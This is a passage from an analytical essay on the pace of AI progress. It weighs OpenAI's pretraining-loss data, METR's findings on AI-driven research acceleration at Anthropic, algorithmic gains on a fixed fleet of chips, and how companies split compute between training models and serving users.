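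OpenAI has published evidence that this process has sped up. In November 2026 it released the pretraining loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

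The sample was small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that the curve's shape is an artefact, though he doubts it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for that. An uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it can't explain a break in 2026.

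A more serious doubt is that the break may have come from OpenAI releasing a backlog, which it can do only once. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research results and computing power piled up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition.

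A rough calculation shows that the backlog was large enough to explain the faster fall in loss. At the faster rate, loss would have fallen by about 0.12 between February and November, or 13% from a start near 0.9. By the rule of thumb that ten times the compute lowers loss by 10%, a drop that size would take about 20 times the compute. OpenAI's computing power had grown about 16-fold in the preceding two years, and two years of better methods at sixfold a year would add another factor of 36. The rule of thumb may not hold for code, but the margin is wide. The loss record is therefore weak evidence that new methods will keep arriving at the faster pace, and another year of data would be a much better test.

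OpenAI's loss broke its trend, but two capability indices did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which might explain the discrepancy.

The evidence from Anthropic is about capability itself. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the results: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and tentatively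 attributes 80% of it to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these findings properly.

If AI speeds up AI research, better AI might speed it up further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. An installed fleet would then be worth far more than one would estimate from its operations per second, and the table of months would soon no longer apply.

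Anthropic's speed-up may simply be another one-off gain, from adopting a technique later than OpenAI did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate at which Anthropic's models improved also doubled once, in late 2025. However, METR's 80% refers to the acceleration in 2026, and METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

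### Whether research can continue on a fixed fleet

Developing new methods requires experiments, which need chips. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Allowing for this extra compute lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half. A company with a fixed fleet can't add compute in the same way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a lack of compute already makes experiments harder for smaller developers to run.

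Tadepalli uses a formula that gives labour slightly more weight than compute. In this formula, a developer that quadruples its research compute in a year and keeps its labour constant makes progress 1.9 times as fast. A halted company could match this only with 3.1 times as much labour, and it would need another 3.1-fold increase the following year.

AI can supply some of that labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. If that estimate is accurate, the gain would make up for a little over one year without new chips. But people tend to overstate their output when they report it themselves, and the AI systems also need chips, so on a fixed fleet they take compute from the experiments they are supposed to speed up.

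Davidson describes a common way to express whether such progress can sustain itself:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

On fixed hardware, each software improvement leads to a larger one if r is above 1, but progress slows if r is below 1. Suppose efficiency rises sixfold a year. If research inputs rise fourfold, r is ln 6 ÷ ln 4, or about 1.3. If they rise sevenfold, perhaps because AI adds so much labour, r is about 0.9. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from nothing to 50-fold, which is too wide a range to show yet which case applies. For a fixed fleet, r must also be corrected for methods that work better at larger scale, though Davidson expects the correction to be small.

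Models would probably keep improving even if pretraining stalled. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (interval 35 to 75%). The gains came from outside pretraining, mainly from post-training. This suggests that progress on a fixed fleet of accelerators would slow but not stop, although post-training also needs compute and Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models.

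### Faster code for old chips

AI systems are also getting better at tuning software for chips that are already installed. The automated system in *InfraRSI* raised average MFU 1.7-fold with very little human work, but MFU started low and ended below what a well-run mixture-of-experts model can reach. Such systems have not been shown to raise the highest MFU a company can reach. They help the company get there faster, so this part of the gain also runs out sooner.

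Better training methods can go further because capability per operation has no fixed ceiling. Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, train a small language model to a set loss as fast as they can on eight H100s. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* (2026) examines the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, about one every nine days. AI agents had begun to appear among the contributors. After nearly two years, participants were evidently still finding ways to train faster on the same hardware, although tricks that work on a small model may not work on a large one.

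However, new methods also work on newer chips. A training recipe that halves the operations a model needs does so on a GB300 as well as on an H100, so a rival that keeps buying chips gets the same twofold gain on a larger fleet. Some methods, such as four-bit training, even favour newer hardware. Continued progress in methods can therefore keep improving a company's models for years after it stops buying chips, but it won't close the gap with companies that are still buying.

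### Better models or more users

A company can use freed compute to train better models, serve more users, or have its models generate more text before answering. If the number of chips is fixed, each use leaves fewer for the others.

Demand could absorb the whole gain within months. If it grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a leader's 1.2- to 1.5-fold gain in serving covers one to two months of new demand, and a laggard's 4.3-fold gain covers less than eight. For the world as a whole, where supply grows 3.4-fold a year, the gap between demand and supply widens by a factor of about 2.9 a year, or 0.3% a day. According to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead*, the head of Google AI Studio guessed that the gap grows by a single-digit percentage every day. Even 1% a day would compound to 38-fold a year, so the guess is better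 evidence of the industry's mood than of the size of the shortage.

The shortage depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second if each prompt had 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. If all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, they alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The chips could easily meet that demand if requests were short, but long agent sessions could exceed the supply.

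These demand figures are based on today's prices and a model of fixed size, and Epoch AI calls them highly uncertain. It expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. That shift would free compute, but more efficient serving makes new uses affordable, which adds to demand.

Anthropic raised usage limits as soon as it announced the Colossus 1 deal, which suggests that it gives users priority when capacity is tight. Outsiders may soon have better evidence, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures the public should be able to track.

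A company that can buy more chips has a good reason to favour users when it allocates freed compute, since their payments fund the next purchase. That reason is weaker when export controls or a lack of electricity keep a company from expanding, because extra revenue won't get it more chips. Such a company may do better to spend the compute on research. A company that stopped buying chips for lack of money will probably have to serve its paying users first, so the gain will do little for its next model.
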